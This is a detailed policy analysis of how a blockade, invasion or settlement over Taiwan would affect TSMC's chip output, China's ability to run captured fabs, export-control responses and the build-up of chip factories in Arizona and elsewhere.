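Gelsinger's 90-day figure is harder to check. He spent years competing with TSMC, and a factory that shuts down in an orderly way should restart faster than one that loses power suddenly. But making an advanced wafer takes about three months, so a factory that lost all its unfinished wafers would need about that long to deliver new ones even if every machine restarted immediately. Bloomberg Economics also says idle factories could need months to resume exports.

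Based on Epoch AI's forecast of Nvidia's 2026 output, a 90-day halt in production would leave the world with about 5.7 million fewer H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than Google, the largest owner, had at the end of 2025. Existing data centres would keep running, and chips already on their way to customers would reduce the effect for a while.

### An invasion

An invasion would probably include a blockade, so the factories would face shortages as well as fighting. Bloomberg Economics expects China to open with missile strikes, along with cyberattacks or cuts to undersea cables. It thinks damage to the factories may be unavoidable even if China doesn't target them, because many military targets are close to industrial areas. Engineers might also refuse to work.

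China could stop Taiwan's chip factories without hitting them, by bombing the electricity system. In the CSIS war games, each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of capacity, and Taiwan can repair 1,738 megawatts a week. About 212 tons a week would cancel out the repairs, and some 7,000 tons would disable the whole system. These figures come from attacks on Ukraine and Iraq, so they are only a rough guide to Taiwan.

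An earlier CSIS project, published in 2023, ran a war game of an invasion 24 times. In most of the games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The Rhodium and German Marshall Fund study assumes rather than predicts that China fails, in order to examine the consequences for China. In its scenario, China loses about 100,000 troops over several months of fighting, and Taiwan suffers about 100,000 casualties, half of them civilians.

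Neither result means that the factories would survive. Even a successful defence could leave them without power, staff or working machines. A quick surrender might barely damage them, though China might not be able to run them. Rebuilding comparable factories elsewhere could take a decade, as Cancian notes, while restarting intact ones might take months. A 2023 RAND study of Taiwan and high-end semiconductors found no good short-term way for the United States to replace the lost capacity.

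### A settlement

A political settlement could leave every machine running. Tankers and cargo planes would keep arriving, insurers would have no reason to withdraw cover because of war, and most engineers would presumably stay, though some might emigrate. The settlement would change who could tell TSMC what to make and whom to supply. Beijing might accept a veto over certain exports and leave Taiwan's government in place, or it might demand full control.

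A voluntary political settlement is hard to distinguish from a coerced one. The Washington think tank FDD, which studied China's options for cutting off Taiwan's energy, argues that Beijing would rather wear Taiwan down until it gives in than start a war (FDD 2025). CSIS reports that during the 2026 fuel crisis, Beijing claimed it could guarantee Taiwan's energy supply if the island gave up its sovereignty. If Taipei accepted such an offer after weeks of blackouts, the agreement might look voluntary on paper.

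Taiwan seems unlikely to unify with China voluntarily. In a 2024 survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research institute, 12.5 percent of respondents agreed that China was trustworthy.

Even without a blockade, the factories could also lose supplies because of Washington's response. Bloomberg Economics suggests the United States might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the chip industry. If BIS treated Taiwan as part of China, as it does Hong Kong, TSMC could need licences for American spare parts and software that it now buys freely. Production might then decline over months or years as machines broke down.

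### Estimates of the economic damage

The most detailed recent estimates come from Bloomberg Economics, which modelled the loss of chips, the disruption of trade and the shock to financial markets. The table gives the effect on GDP in the first year.

| Scenario | World | Taiwan | China | United States | What happens to the factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War involving the United States | −9.6% | −40% | −11% | −6.6% | Cut off for a year, probably with some damage |
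| Blockade | −5.3% | −12.5% | −8.9% | −3.2% | Cut off for a year, possibly intact |
| Higher tensions | −0.2% | | −0.6% | −0.2% | Still running, with slightly less trade |

The loss in the war scenario is $10.6 trillion. Bloomberg's earlier estimates, from 2024, were similar, at about $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade. Both editions model a year-long crisis, though the economists say in the 2026 edition that a blockade would probably end much sooner and that a war might last only a few months.

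The results depend heavily on how well companies cope without Taiwanese chips. Under the model's assumption that production falls in line with chip supply, a blockade cuts output of smartphones and other advanced electronics by 60 percent. Stockpiles would reduce the damage, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP. Cancian reaches a similar upper figure from a 2016 RAND study, which estimated losses for the United States and China in a long, severe war that were about 50 percent higher than Bloomberg's estimates.

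Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, from December 2022, estimates that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion in trade and business revenue at risk. Up to $1.6 trillion of that is the revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips. The estimate doesn't measure lost GDP, so it isn't directly comparable to Bloomberg's numbers, though people often set the two side by side. Rhodium called it a minimum because it leaves out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects. It covers only the start of a blockade, so it makes no assumption about whether the factories would survive. Full sanctions on China by the G7 countries could cost another $3 trillion, according to a later study by Rhodium and the Atlantic Council that Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post.

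None of these figures measures the loss of AI chips, which would be proportionally larger. According to Bloomberg, Taiwan makes 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, a category that includes phone and PC processors made elsewhere. Taiwan's share of AI chips outside China is much higher. Bloomberg also warns that a collapse in AI investment could make American losses worse than its model shows.

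### How likely each outcome is

Bloomberg Economics considers rising tensions, short of a major crisis, the most likely course over the next five years. It rates the chance of rising tensions and of the status quo as "medium", and the chance of war or reconciliation as "low". Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* says Bloomberg rates the chance of a blockade as "very low", but Bloomberg's own report describes the probability of a total blockade as "low". Bloomberg gives no percentages for these ratings. Its economists argue that a blockade could lead to war without giving Beijing control of Taiwan.

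Other analysts take the milder forms of coercion more seriously. The Taipei Times article argues that stopping some fuel ships would be easier for Beijing than an invasion and wouldn't require it to seize territory. Cancian's team disputes that a blockade is an easy option. In five of the CSIS games, players could escalate as they liked, and two of those games ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. The team considers war with China unlikely but takes no position on how likely a blockade is.

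American officials have often mentioned 2027, because Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the region, told Congress in 2021 that China wanted its forces to be ready by that year. Being ready would not mean that China had decided to attack. Swift thought the date had received too much attention and said he had been just as worried about a crisis in the years before it. The Rhodium and German Marshall Fund study adds that Xi might act even if he expected heavy losses, particularly if he believed that Taiwan was about to separate permanently with Washington's support.

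## Whether China could run the factories after taking them

If China gained control of Taiwan, TSMC's buildings survived, and power and shipping resumed, the factories would still need foreign parts, chemicals and technical help every week. If suppliers stopped deliveries, the lines that use EUV machines would probably fail within months, while many older lines could run for years.

Defense Priorities calls it implausible that China could keep the factories producing after a takeover. It cites an industry study that found at least 50 bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. It also reports remarks by two people who expected more from a takeover. A Chinese economist argued in 2022 that "we must seize TSMC" if China faced sanctions like Russia's, and Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, feared that the United States might end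 up "two generations behind".

### What a leading-edge factory needs

TSMC doesn't publish its stocks of parts and chemicals, so the times below are rough estimates. They assume a complete cut-off.

| Need | Main suppliers | Chinese substitute | How long output might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and service for EUV machines | ASML, with lasers from TRUMPF and mirrors from Zeiss | None | Weeks to months, falling steadily |
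| Parts for other machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Fairly good for etching and deposition, poor for inspection | Several months to two years |
| EUV photoresist (light-sensitive film) | Japanese companies | None in volume | A few months |
| Gases | Several countries | Good for most, but China imports helium too | Months for helium, longer for most others |
| Masks | TSMC, using Japanese blanks | Poor for EUV | Years for existing chips, months for new ones |
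| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Partial | No effect on existing chips |
| Chip designs | Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others | Huawei, Xiaomi, Alibaba and others | Existing designs would remain in the factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, in small quantities | No effect on wafers; AI chips until stocks ran out |
| Experienced engineers | TSMC and its suppliers | Too few who know EUV | Days, if most stayed away |

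EUV machines need so much upkeep that they "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, according to people quoted in *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg report published in the Bangkok Post. They didn't say how quickly. ASML lets certain customers do some routine maintenance, so TSMC's staff could keep the machines running for a while, but the staff can't make the parts.

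A simple model gives an idea of the decline. Assume that an EUV machine runs for six months on average before it needs a part that only ASML can supply, and that these failures happen at random:

share of machines still working = e^(−months since the cut-off ÷ 6)

After three months 61 percent of the machines would still work, after six months 37 percent, and after a year 14 percent. The six-month average behind these figures is only an assumption. Engineers could slow the decline by using up spares and taking parts from broken machines. Russian airlines have kept Western jets flying since 2022 partly this way, and also with smuggled parts. But thousands of similar jets around the world can supply parts, while ASML had shipped only a little over 200 EUV machines by 2024 and knows who bought them, so parts for those machines would probably be harder to smuggle.

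Photoresist would be the next problem. Two Japanese companies, JSR and Shin-Etsu, control 75 percent of the market, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. Photoresist usually spoils within a year, so China couldn't stockpile enough for a long cut-off. But when Japan tightened controls on EUV photoresist exports to South Korea during a political dispute in 2019, Samsung kept its factories running, reportedly with supplies from Belgium. So a partial embargo may achieve little.

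Masks, design software and chip designs matter less at first. The factory would already hold the masks for Nvidia's current chips, so it could physically go on printing them without Nvidia's permission. Making new chips would be harder, because a Chinese company that had designed a chip for SMIC would have to redesign it for TSMC's process. A few Chinese companies, such as Xiaomi, already have a chip designed for that process.

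Memory would limit what China gained from those wafers. SMIC can probably already make more AI dies than China has high-bandwidth memory for, so extra dies from TSMC would add few finished AI chips. However, Micron makes some of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan, and it made the memory dies for recent versions without EUV. Those lines might keep running longer than TSMC's most advanced ones, and they could be more valuable to Huawei.

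All of this work depends on experienced people. ASML and the American toolmakers keep engineers close to TSMC's factories, and most of them would presumably leave. Defense Priorities expects that an occupier would also struggle to keep TSMC's engineers. China could send people from SMIC, but their work there has given them no experience with EUV.

### Lines that don't need EUV

In the third quarter of 2026, 69 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue came from the 2-, 3- and 5-nanometre nodes, which all need EUV machines. The other 31 percent came from 7 nanometres and older nodes, which mostly use DUV machines. SMIC's engineers know DUV machines well, and Chinese companies make more of the chemicals for them than for EUV machines. The older factories would also have plenty of work. Stratechery's *Chips and China* explains that many customers want the same chip for as long as they make the product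 it goes into, so TSMC earns money from old factories long after it has paid for them.

Even these lines would need some foreign help. The Tom's Hardware article *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that advanced DUV machines in Chinese factories might become inoperable the following year if ASML couldn't service them. China now has its own immersion machines on the way, but only a few.

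The 7-nanometre lines would matter most for AI. TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers brought in roughly $3.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, that is about 125,000 wafers a month, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 for SMIC's entire advanced capacity this year. Some of TSMC's 7-nanometre products use EUV for a few layers, so China couldn't maintain all of that output. But even half of it would double China's supply of advanced wafers. As CXMT or a captured Micron factory made more memory, Huawei could use the additional wafers.

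### The Hong Kong precedent

US export rules treat Taiwan as a separate destination from China. They once did the same for Hong Kong, under a 1992 law that kept separate treatment in place after Britain returned the city to China in 1997. The arrangement depended on Hong Kong's autonomy. In 2020 it ended within about seven months, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) recounts:

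- May 21: China's legislature announced plans for a national security law for Hong Kong.
- May 27: The US secretary of state certified to Congress that Hong Kong no longer warranted separate treatment.
- June 30: BIS suspended the licence exceptions that were available for Hong Kong but not for mainland China.
- July 14: President Trump signed an order that gave agencies 15 days to start removing the remaining differences.
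- December 23: BIS deleted Hong Kong's separate entry and put it in China's country groups, including D:5.

Goods already in transit could still arrive under the old terms until January 22, 2021. Hong Kong kept its own customs service and export-control system, but BIS argued that the US government could no longer distinguish exports to Hong Kong from exports to China. So even if a settlement let Taiwan keep its own customs service, the US might still treat exports to Taiwan as exports to China.

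BIS could probably act faster on Taiwan. Taiwan's export status doesn't depend on a finding of autonomy like the one in the 1992 law, and BIS can change its country groups without asking for public comment. The 2020 rule took Hong Kong off a list of "cooperating governments" but left Taiwan on it, and BIS could remove Taiwan in the same way.

If BIS counted Taiwan as part of China, its existing controls on Chinese chip factories would apply to TSMC's advanced lines. American engineers would need licences to help there. TSMC would also count as headquartered in a D:5 country. The tests that Morrison Foerster describes also apply to such companies' operations abroad, so TSMC's factories in Japan and Germany could face restrictions unless BIS made an exception. Nvidia would probably need a licence to send TSMC the design of its next AI chip.

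That last consequence did not arise with Hong Kong, which made no advanced chips that American companies needed. If Washington applied the rules strictly, it would cut off its own supply along with China's. It might instead license spare parts for production lines that served American customers, in return for a promise of deliveries. Inspectors would then have to check where the chips went, and they would need Beijing's permission to do so.

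### Which suppliers would have to stop

The Dutch government would have to block ASML's spare parts, software updates and service visits as well as new machines. Germany would have to do the same for TRUMPF and Zeiss. Japan would have to stop exports of photoresist, mask blanks and Tokyo Electron's parts, and South Korea would have to stop exports of memory chips.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that a leading-edge factory can't work if any one of these essential suppliers drops out. If that is right, an embargo by the Netherlands alone could stop EUV production, even if Japan kept selling photoresist. But China can replace more of what older lines use, so one ally that refused to join the embargo could be enough to keep those lines running.

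Allied governments might hesitate to join an embargo. Pham and Scholten note that Trump's tariff threats have strained relations with Europe, and that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, courted European leaders in March 2026. Beijing could also threaten to withhold rare earths from any country that joined. Maremonti finds in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* that Europe and Taiwan have largely overlooked joint planning for supply shocks, so governments might have to work out an embargo during a crisis, and the factories could bring in more parts until they did.

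ASML would have a financial reason to lobby against a long embargo. Asia Times' *ASML as the last polite monopolist* (2026) argues that only TSMC can buy enough of the newest machines to pay for ASML's research, and that ASML's expected revenue would collapse if TSMC stopped investing. But the loss might be temporary, since Intel, Samsung and TSMC's plants abroad would need many more machines to replace Taiwan's output.

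The United States could pressure reluctant suppliers by having BIS end Japan's and the Netherlands' exemption from its wider equipment rule. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would also try to bring ASML's shipments under US law. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* recommends that the United States and its allies jointly discourage and tightly regulate any movement of chip factories and equipment to China. A common policy would be safer than threatening ASML, because the company also needs the Dutch government's support.

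Part of the support system would already be on the island. TRUMPF says it is investing in a centre at its Taiwan site to repair large volumes of products locally. China could seize the tools and stock there, but would eventually need more parts from Germany.

### Switching the machines off

ASML told the Dutch government that it could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, according to two sources in the Bangkok Post article. The Netherlands had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks. The report rests on anonymous sources, as ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) called it unclear how the remote shutdown would work, but noted that the machines need regular servicing anyway.

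Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would make its factories inoperable. Pham and Scholten think he meant that TSMC depends on its supply network, and they cite the reported shut-off as part of the same warning to China.

A remote shutdown would mainly stop production sooner. If the machines would fail within months without ASML's parts, switching them off on the first day would deny China those months of production and the chance to study a working line. Unlike demolition, a shutdown may also be reversible, so ASML could restart the machines after a ceasefire or a failed invasion. The public reports don't say who would order the shutdown, or whether it would still work once an occupier controlled the factory's network.

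### The "Broken Nest" proposal

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in a US Army War College journal, proposed a harsher approach. It argued that the United States could no longer count on stopping an invasion, so it should help make Taiwan not worth conquering. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities, and the destruction would have to be automatic enough for Beijing to believe the threat. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate skilled staff and offer them refuge, and would plan sanctions on chip exports to China.

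The title comes from a Chinese proverb about whether any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris compared the plan to Sweden's threat to wreck its iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded. They proposed pairing the threat with reassurance for Beijing, including a clear statement that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. They acknowledged the plan's weaknesses: Taiwan would dislike the threat, China might not believe it, and making it meant accepting that China could probably conquer the island.

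China has since become less dependent on TSMC. McKinney and Harris expected the loss of TSMC's factories to paralyse Chinese high-tech industry, but American rules now keep most Chinese designers out of its advanced lines. Destroying those lines would hurt Nvidia's customers far more than Huawei's. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* reports a theory that Beijing would rather destroy the factories than capture them. That seems inconsistent with Beijing's claim to Taiwan, but the theory shows how far the assumption that China depends on TSMC has weakened.

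Taiwanese officials have mostly answered that demolition is unnecessary. The head of the National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, said in 2022 that China could capture the hen but get no golden eggs. The bureau argued that TSMC can't make leading-edge chips without foreign equipment and very pure materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Security Bureau*. Taiwan's economics ministry has argued much the same. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, was more pessimistic and told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that a war would destroy everything, including TSMC.

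Others object that the plan would harm Taiwan's defence. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that the island needs advanced chips for its missiles, and prefers a chip embargo on China. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that a threat of demolition would be credible. It takes evacuating key staff more seriously, because they know things that aren't in any manual. But many might refuse to leave their families or abandon the island during an attack.

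Some Americans have nevertheless talked as if Washington might destroy the factories itself. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, compared the idea to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He later said three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy TSMC, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). Before becoming the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, Elbridge Colby also repeatedly argued for disabling or destroying TSMC if China invaded. These remarks alarmed people in Taiwan, but none is declared US policy.

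If the suppliers' embargo works, demolishing the factories would deny China little more than a few months of output and some knowledge. If the embargo fails, demolition would deny China much more, but it would also end any chance of restarting the factories for everyone else.

### A settlement that keeps staff and suppliers

China's best chance of running the EUV lines would be an agreement that most engineers and foreign governments could accept. In August 2026 a Beijing-linked social media account that comments on Taiwan set out three promises for TSMC after unification. As Yam News summarises them, TSMC would keep its managerial independence and property rights, gain closer access to the mainland market, and share the benefits with smaller companies and households. None of the three promises covers how TSMC would keep its foreign suppliers.

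If the promises held and Taiwan went on exporting to American customers, the Netherlands and Japan might see little reason to stop deliveries. TSMC could then run its best lines for years. China would own the factories in a sense, but it couldn't freely decide what they made, because an order to supply Huawei could bring on the embargo that the settlement had avoided.

Beijing could also gain control without an invasion by buying a majority stake in TSMC. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese military pressure cuts the company's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Buyers with credit from China's state investment fund then offer to buy 51 percent, which would cost $153 billion at the lower price. Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taipei accepts.

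If a Chinese buyer acquired TSMC, BIS could apply its chip rules without deciding anything about Taiwan's political status. Those rules already cover companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, so TSMC could count as Chinese from the day of the sale. Controls on equipment depend more on where a factory is, so BIS might need to amend them. Although a purchase would be easier to present as peaceful, TSMC could therefore still lose its suppliers.

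### What China could learn

Defense Priorities reports that a US congressional commission concluded in 2021 that China would lack the resources to run captured factories "in the immediate term", which leaves open what it could do later. Even if the factories had stopped, they would be worth studying. China built its own EUV prototype partly from pieces of older ASML machines. In Taiwan, Chinese engineers would have complete modern machines, along with maintenance records and perhaps some of the people who maintained them.

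Copying the machines would still take years. Engineers may be able to measure a Zeiss mirror but not polish another one to the same accuracy, and much of the knowledge is held by ASML's suppliers outside Taiwan. Captured machines would probably help most with problems that Chinese teams had already identified, such as why their own light source was too dim. If China would otherwise get working EUV chips around 2030, capturing the machines might save it a few years of work, but probably not all of it.

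TSMC's process knowledge could help SMIC sooner. It covers how to clean, etch and inspect each layer, and which small changes reduce defects. SMIC could apply some of that to its existing machines. If TSMC's methods halved Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate for SMIC, the yield of 400-square-millimetre dies would rise from 35 to 59 percent:

e^(−0.13 × 4) = 0.59

SMIC would get about 70 percent more working dies from the same wafers, without a single EUV machine.

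Some of this knowledge already reaches China. *Star Hostage* (Brazil and Brazil, 2026) found that staff had moved from TSMC's operations in mainland China to several sanctioned Chinese companies. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, once led research at TSMC. But TSMC's mainland factories make older chips, and an engineer who changes jobs usually knows only one part of the process. Control of Taiwan could give China access to whole teams and their records of failed experiments, if enough of the staff were willing to explain those records.

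## Chip factories outside Taiwan

TSMC's first factory in Arizona can make the dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the dies then go to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan's factories stopped today, production of most AI chips made in America would stop too. The first large packaging plants in Arizona should open in 2028 or soon after.

### What is running and what is only planned

TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona includes 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). One of the 12 is producing. Most of the Arizona dates below come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

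| Plant | Process | Status in early December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, roughly 2 nm | Producing | Since October 2025 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm and older | Producing | Already under way |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
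| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Under construction | 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | Under construction | Early 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Under construction | Before 2029 |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth and fifth fabs | Not fixed | Early site work | No date |
| TSMC Arizona, the other six plants | 2 nm and below, packaging | Announced | No date |

A16 is a refined version of the 2-nanometre process. TSMC also has a fab in Japan that makes older chips and is building another in Germany, but neither is suitable for AI processors.

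The third Arizona fab may start production well before the end of the decade. Its machines should begin arriving in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second fab is supposed to reach volume production about nine months after its first machines arrive. If the third took nine to twelve months, it would start in the summer or autumn of 2028, though a newer process could easily take longer.

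TSMC has missed dates in Arizona before. TSMC (2022) planned to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2026. It later moved the date to 2028, and in January 2026 it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported. TechPowerUp blames the early delays on labour problems, rising costs and cultural differences, and says TSMC has since found reliable local contractors.

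The newest promises are much less definite. When analysts asked in July about the latest $100 billion, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market. In October he confirmed that a team was assessing sites in Texas, 张 reports. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report of a second American base there. Wei was also discussing using Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk plans to build, and insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant it used.

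### What Arizona still needs from Taiwan

Packaging is the most urgent need. In April 2026 a TSMC executive said the company aimed to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The American packaging company Amkor has agreed to do similar work for TSMC's customers at its own Arizona plant. But most of TSMC's packaging expansion is in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how former sugarcane fields in Chiayi county are becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

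Amkor's plants in South Korea and Intel's in New Mexico and Malaysia could take over some packaging in an emergency. But a package designed for TSMC's lines needs changes and new tests before another company can make it, which would probably take many months even if everyone cooperated.

The Arizona site also depends on people and knowledge from Taiwan. In 2024, about half of its roughly 2,200 employees had come from there. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan, so if Arizona were cut off, it would lose the engineers who know those processes best and would struggle to introduce them. It could probably keep making existing chips, since Wei said in January that its defect rate was almost as low as Taiwan's.

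Supplies seem a smaller problem. Wei said in 2025 that TSMC shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona because American acid cost about five times as much. In a crisis, TSMC could buy local acid at the higher price, but some specialised chemicals and parts may have no local supplier.

### How many AI chips Arizona could make

TSMC says only that the Arizona site will make "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. Its original 2020 plan was for 20,000 a month, which is a reasonable guess for the first fab's output.

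Much of that capacity goes to phones and tablets. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. A wafer holds about 580 phone processors of 110 square millimetres each. If 90 percent of them work, making 100 million working processors takes about 190,000 wafers, or 16,000 a month. Some of Apple's chips are smaller, so the actual wafer count is probably lower, but Apple must be taking a large part of the fab's output.

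The fab could make many AI chips if TSMC allocated more wafers to them. A Blackwell B300 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and about 63 such dies fit on a wafer. Nvidia can switch off the faulty parts of a die and use the rest, so this estimate assumes that 70 percent of dies are usable. That gives 22 chips per wafer, each equal to about 2.3 H100s.

| Share of 20,000 wafers a month | B300s a year | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's forecast 2026 output |
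|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 million | 3 million | 13% |
| All | 5.3 million | 12 million | about 53% |

These figures count dies, which must be packaged to become working chips. About 15 B300 packages fit on one packaging wafer, so packaging even the 1.3 million would take more than 7,000 wafers a month. That is about 8 percent of the 90,000 a month that forecasters expected TSMC to reach in Taiwan by the end of 2026. Packagers elsewhere don't publish comparable numbers, but few could find that much spare capacity during a shortage.

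The Arizona factory also can't yet make Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, which uses a 3-nanometre process. Until the second factory there starts production in 2027, losing supply from Taiwan would limit Nvidia to its previous generation of chips.

### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung has the most capacity of TSMC's rivals and also makes high-bandwidth memory. Its plant in Taylor, Texas, was supposed to open in 2024, but Samsung delayed it to 2026 because it had too few customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from the plant. The contract gives Samsung a reason to finish the plant, but Nvidia and Google would still need to adapt their chip designs before Samsung could make them.

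Wei told reporters in June that Samsung had set out some 20 years ago to catch up with TSMC within ten years, and he called that goal a "pipe dream", Wang reports. An industry commentator at SemiWiki claims more narrowly that TSMC's 3-nanometre process has no competition among foundries that work for outside customers. Both claims are consistent with Samsung's small share of foundry revenue, but a long stoppage in Taiwan would still send customers to Samsung.

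Intel put its 18A process into mass production in Arizona in October 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. The US government had bought about 10 percent of the company two months earlier. In June 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said Intel would keep using TSMC to make some of its advanced chips. Intel seems unlikely to replace TSMC for other companies soon if it can't or won't make all its own chips.

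Rapidus, which the Japanese government set up with large manufacturers, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. It has never run a commercial factory, so its first customers will take a considerable risk. Even if it meets its schedule, its initial output will be small.

### Why a design can't simply move

A rival's 2-nanometre node differs from TSMC's in the sizes, spacing and electrical behaviour of its transistors and wires. A designer who changes foundry therefore has to go through roughly these steps:

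1. Learn the new foundry's rules, then redraw the circuits and check that every signal still arrives on time. The designer also needs new versions of ready-made blocks, such as the connections to memory, that other companies supply.
2. Make test chips. Each round takes several months.
3. Make the full chip, find the faults and often repeat the last step with corrected masks.
4. Qualify the product, by running samples hot and at high voltage for weeks to find early failures, and by testing them in complete servers.
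5. Reserve a production line and raise its output.

Wei said on a January earnings call that preparation takes two to three years and reaching full production takes another one to two (TSMC (2026)). The total of three to five years is a little less than the five he gave in July.

The new line then has to produce enough working dies. Under the simple yield model used earlier for Huawei's chips, 44 percent of Blackwell-sized dies would be free of defects at a foundry with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, compared with 9 percent at a foundry with 0.3. The second foundry would need five times as many wafers to produce the same number of perfect dies, although switching off faulty parts would narrow the difference. These defect rates are only examples, as neither Samsung nor Intel publishes its own.

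Some companies avoid the delay by designing for two foundries from the start. Tesla, for example, planned to have both Samsung and TSMC make its AI5 chip. Designing for two foundries means paying for much of the design work twice, and few companies have wanted to do that for a second supplier whose chips might be worse.

Moving a chip's production from TSMC's plants in Taiwan to those in Arizona is far easier than switching to another manufacturer. The process is meant to be the same, so the customer can keep its design and mainly has to qualify it on the new line. GeekRadar reports that AMD has already validated its fifth-generation server processors in Phoenix. For American designers, TSMC's plants abroad can therefore replace those in Taiwan much faster than Samsung or Intel could.

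### Why TSMC is building in America

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise factories in the United States. The government offered TSMC's Arizona subsidiary up to $6.6 billion of it, which is only 2.5 percent of $265 billion. A tax credit matters more. Congress raised it in 2025 from 25 to 35 percent of eligible spending, so TSMC earns as much from the credit on $19 billion of spending as from the whole grant. Congress limited the credit to projects that start construction by the end of 2026, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab on December 4.

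Tariffs provide a second incentive. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in America. Taiwan would support another $250 billion, mainly through credit guarantees, to bring in suppliers. It is unclear how much of this is new money, since TSMC alone had already pledged $165 billion.

In return, the United States promised lower general tariffs and favourable treatment under any duties on semiconductors. A Taiwanese company building a US plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying those duties, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. For a new plant that will make 20,000 wafers a month, the company could import 50,000 a month from Taiwan duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. This allowance is worth little while the duties cover few chips, but would be worth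 a great deal if Washington taxed most imported chips. The threat of a wider tariff may therefore do more to encourage building than the current tariff.

The Commerce Department presents TSMC's extra $100 billion as a result of the agreement, while Wei credits demand from American customers. Both have an obvious interest in their own explanation. Customer demand is probably enough to explain the fabs already under construction, since TSMC can sell everything it makes, but politics better explains the announcement of a huge total with no dates.

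Arizona still costs TSMC money. Its finance chief said in October that new foreign fabs would lower its gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in the next few years. At third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, two points is about $930 million a quarter, which TSMC can afford with a margin of 66 percent.

### Taiwan's limits on moving technology

For years Taiwan expected TSMC's foreign fabs to stay at least one process generation behind its newest fabs in Taiwan, a policy known as N-1. In April 2025 Taiwan's parliament changed the law to let the government block foreign investments that harm national security. A month later, Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported that the government was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes. By the end of that year officials were describing a stricter policy, N-2, a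 gap of two generations.

Taiwan's government wants to keep the research jobs, the tax revenue and the best engineers on the island, and it worries about trade secrets. Many Taiwanese also believe that the factories give other countries a reason to protect Taiwan. TSMC has its own reasons to start each new manufacturing process in Taiwan, where the engineers who developed it can go into the factory and fix problems.

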